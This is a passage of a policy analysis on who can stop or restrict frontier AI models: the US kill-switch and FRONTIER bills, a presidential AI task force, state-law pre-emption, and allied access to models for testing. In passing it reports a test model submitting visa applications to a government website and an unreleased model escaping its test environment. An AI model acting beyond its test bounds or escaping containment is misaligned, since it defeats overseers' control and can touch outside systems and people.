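According to Broadband Breakfast, Homeland Security could order a shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, but it apparently wouldn't need their agreement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development. If both bills passed unchanged, Homeland Security might shut down a model after a serious incident while Commerce, having tested a fix, wanted to restore the model for network defenders. Neither bill clearly provides for this disagreement.

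Even with both powers in place, neither department would have clear authority to stop a model that had proved dangerous in tests but had not yet caused an incident or posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

The bills also sit with different House committees, the AI Kill Switch Act with Homeland Security and the FRONTIER Act with Energy and Commerce. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that would have involved as many as eight committees, so its drafters split it up. Eleven of the resulting bills cleared the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor* (2026). The original draft would have put oversight in CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption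 Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is about ten times what CAISI has received since 2024.

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he has renamed "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) names three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's head of personnel. That list may be incomplete, but it includes nobody from Commerce or Homeland Security, the departments most likely to order a stop.

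Clayton called the government the "cop on the beat", but the Force's powers are unclear. On 9 October it announced that developers must report and fix security incidents involving their models. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying an Axios report, notes that the announcement included no penalties and no way to check compliance. Eight days later the Force was still considering mandatory reporting rules, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Its recommendations are due by 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation.

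One incident shows why a single reporting route would help. Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website between May and August. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. Anthropic also dealt with the Force, which told it to help those affected and prevent a repeat. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require a report to Homeland Security within 15 days, though its exclusion for structured testing might cover this case. Nobody has settled which body should decide whether the model may keep running.

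The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, the task force is to coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI, keep offices from working against each other, recommend priorities and serve as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It can ask offices to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges, but the memorandum creating it doesn't appear to give it a veto. The National Law Review expects notification to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers one more place to argue their case. The task force may prevent contradictory prosecutions within the department, but it has no authority over Commerce, Homeland Security or the states.

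### State law and the new Congress

The Justice Department's task force has also taken over the work of an earlier group whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The federal government and the states disagree over pre-emption, the principle that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December Trump tried something similar with Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to sue states and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from those with "onerous" laws. Governors from both parties objected, including Florida Republican Ron DeSantis, who argued that an executive order can't block states (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Five months later, the steps planned at Commerce, the FTC and the FCC had all stalled,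 according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws are void where they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. No court had settled the question by the end of November, but pressure on states may already have had some effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

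As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new risk disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers. The office of Lori Trahan, who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. In November she proposed a federal minimum standard instead, which would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

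A federal floor, or minimum standard, leaves stricter state laws in place, but someone has to decide which law is stricter. Suppose Illinois requires an annual audit with full access to a developer's documents, and a federal law requires two audits a year with less access. A developer could argue that the federal law is more protective and refuse to comply with the state law. Until a court ruled, the developer might face both sets of auditors or only the one it preferred. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by comparing the laws duty by duty, or by naming an official to decide within a fixed period.

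Industry groups want one set of national AI rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warns that differing state rules are hardest on small companies and could drive some services out of a state. His association estimates that federal pre-emption of state rules would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that most of this is extra tax revenue that depends on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption.

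Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave risks that cross state lines, such as catastrophes, to the federal government and let states handle matters like fraud and children's safety. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he told a panel a three-year freeze on state laws would be "a lifetime in AI". His division is attractive for decisions to stop a frontier model, because separate decisions by fifty states would be unworkable and the harm wouldn't stay in one state. But overriding the states' safety rules before Congress passes a law would leave no rules in their place.

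The original draft would have ended both the freeze on state powers and the federal disclosure and audit duties after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress had deadlocked, states would have regained control on the same day that federal oversight lapsed, and most would have had little chance to prepare.

In November's midterm elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and several state attorney general offices. Democrats in Congress can now block a bill that simply removes state protections. But Trump can still veto a new system of federal oversight, because Democrats are up to 31 votes short of the two-thirds they would need to override him in a full House, and 11 short in the Senate. If neither side compromises, the present arrangement will continue.

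Democrats may also disagree among themselves about who should write the rules. Hakeem Jeffries, their expected Speaker, had left open the idea of a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. One committee would make conflicting bills less likely, though also give AI companies a single set of members to lobby.

### American control over access abroad

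Foreign governments have no vote in these disputes, although their hospitals, banks and ministries use the most capable American models. In spring 2026 Anthropic wanted to give more companies access to Mythos for defensive work, and the White House refused. According to *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi based on press reports, the EU was pressing for access for its key firms at the time, and Anthropic wanted to agree. Anthropic complied with the refusal, although thezvi doubts that the government had a clear legal basis for it.

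The EU could do little in response. Its AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a model in Europe, but that power doesn't help in obtaining one. A European bank that wanted to use Mythos to check its software for weaknesses depended on a decision made in Washington for reasons the bank couldn't examine.

In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

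The British institute already lacked access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to selected American organisations on 1 September. But it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. The two facts are compatible if the policy only required American tests to come first, but that would not explain why Britain still lacked access to Mythos 5.1 after its release.

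On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had withdrawn its objection. The companies and the White House had not commented when The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* carried the story. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said his government had worked to keep its access to models before release. He told Bloomberg he was very confident that Britain could test the latest generation, but that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

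Britain can't block a frontier model, so the dispute was only about evidence. Such a dispute would matter more if Parliament created the regulator that a Commons committee has proposed, because that regulator would rely on the institute's technical work. A foreign government could then deny the regulator the tests it needed to justify using its power to stop a model. The two governments also still disagree about regulation (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Britain wants common international standards, while Trump prefers companies to police themselves.

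### Conflict, gaps, leniency and reach

There have been few clear cases of conflicting orders so far, though they attract the most attention. The closest in frontier AI is the pressure on Anthropic over Mythos, with the EU wanting wider access and the White House refusing it. But Anthropic could satisfy the White House without breaking any European law. A true conflict would arise if, for example, Homeland Security ordered a company to shut down a model while a court in another country ordered it to keep serving a hospital under contract. The company would probably obey whichever overseer could punish it more severely, even if the other had better evidence.

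Gaps in oversight have done more harm. Some FAA certification engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, although others at the agency knew that Boeing had changed it. OpenAI's unreleased model escaped its test environment before Congress had a bill to cover such incidents, and the bill that followed might still not apply. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, an assessment of 24 countries led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The exchange of risk information across borders was also clearly weak. The assessment used only public information, so some countries may have better arrangements than it found, but secret arrangements are of little use to overseers in other countries.

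AI developers have fewer ways than banks to choose a lenient overseer. Banks could change charters, and Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient its supervisor was. An American AI developer can't escape export controls by moving its headquarters from California to Texas, but it can choose among outside auditors, release a model first where the rules are loosest, or lobby to be overseen by the government it expects to be more lenient. Because companies prefer a single federal rulebook, legislators should look closely at how much money and staff the federal overseer would have, though this preference doesn't prove that companies want weak rules.

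A local overseer can be strict even when it has an economic reason to be lenient. State bank examiners were softer because they worried about the local economy. The United States has a similar reason to go easy on AI companies, since most of the leading ones are based there, but in June it forced Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. Concern for national security can outweigh concern for a domestic industry, at least when the danger is a cyberattack on the government's own networks. An American overseer might be less strict about a danger that fell mainly on people abroad.

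The June order had a global effect, whereas China's ban on the 737 MAX applied only in Chinese airspace. An order to the company that hosts a model can cut off users in every country, so foreign users face a different mix of oversight errors from Americans. Suppose American and European overseers each wrongly stop 5% of acceptable models and miss 20% of dangerous ones, independently of each other. If a European stop applies only in Europe but an American one applies everywhere, the results are as follows.

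| Users | Acceptable models they lose | Dangerous models they remain exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 5% | 20% |
| Europeans, if both overseers can test | 9.75% | 4% |
| Europeans, if only the American overseer can test | 5% | 20% |

The last row assumes that Europe never orders a stop without evidence of its own. With two independent overseers, Europeans lose more acceptable models but are exposed to a fifth as many dangerous ones. Blocking foreign tests removes that extra protection. American users lose some protection too, because a foreign overseer that finds a fault can warn their government, even though its orders don't apply in the United States.

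This redundancy is the best argument for keeping oversight divided. It justifies the extra wrongful stops when a missed danger could cause severe and irreversible harm, provided the overseers actually examine the product separately. It is much less valuable for ordinary faults.

### A lead authority, recognition and shared evidence

The best way to handle conflicting orders is to name a lead authority. When the FDIC and a state examine a larger bank together, both send examiners, but only one agency leads in assigning the rating. Congress could similarly make one department responsible for stopping and restarting frontier models, and require Commerce, Homeland Security and the NSA to send it their evidence. The developer would then receive one order and know which department to ask to lift it.

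However, a lead authority can be wrong or reluctant, as the FAA was in March 2019. Other agencies should be able to require a written decision from it within a few days. They could also keep the power to order a short emergency stop that only the lead authority could extend. The Super Intelligence Force isn't yet a lead authority, since it has no announced power to settle disagreements between departments. A lead authority also can't easily work across borders, because no government is likely to let another decide which dangers its citizens must accept.

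Mutual recognition means that one overseer accepts another's work instead of repeating it. Federal bank regulators sometimes accept a state examination in place of their own, and by 2007 all but four states had formal agreements. The regulators first consider the quality of the state's reports, its budget and its accreditation. These checks can show that a state is able to examine a bank, but they evidently didn't make state examiners as willing as federal ones to give it a bad rating.

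Recognizing other countries' work would save time in AI, where testers are few and models change quickly. Recognition is safest when it covers test results but not final approvals. If Britain accepted every American approval, an American mistake would become a British one, much as the FAA's mistake over MCAS spread to other countries. Automatically accepting every American order to stop a system would spread wrongful orders in the same way. If Britain accepted only the results of particular tests, its own staff could run different ones.

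Overseers can keep most of the benefits of redundancy if they share evidence but decide separately. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report recommends coordinated evaluations that produce comparable results open to review, and joint arrangements for reporting and responding to incidents. It would divide responsibility according to how much control each party actually has over a model, its access to information and its ability to respond. A common incident form, sent at once to every overseer with a say, would also close some of the gaps between American departments.

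The overseers would also need the raw results and the details of how testers worked, so that they don't all inherit the errors of one report. Secrecy makes sharing this material difficult. A government that uses a new model to find a way into its own networks won't want to tell even close allies until it has fixed the weakness.

A time limit could meet that concern without excluding the allies. Trump's June executive order already envisages the government having a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The United States could use the first two weeks to find and fix its most urgent weaknesses, then let British and European testers work alongside its own for the rest of the period. If Washington wanted longer, it would have to ask for an extension and give its partners at least a general reason. Access would otherwise begin on a fixed day by default, so a slow or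 silent official in one country couldn't keep the evidence from all the others.
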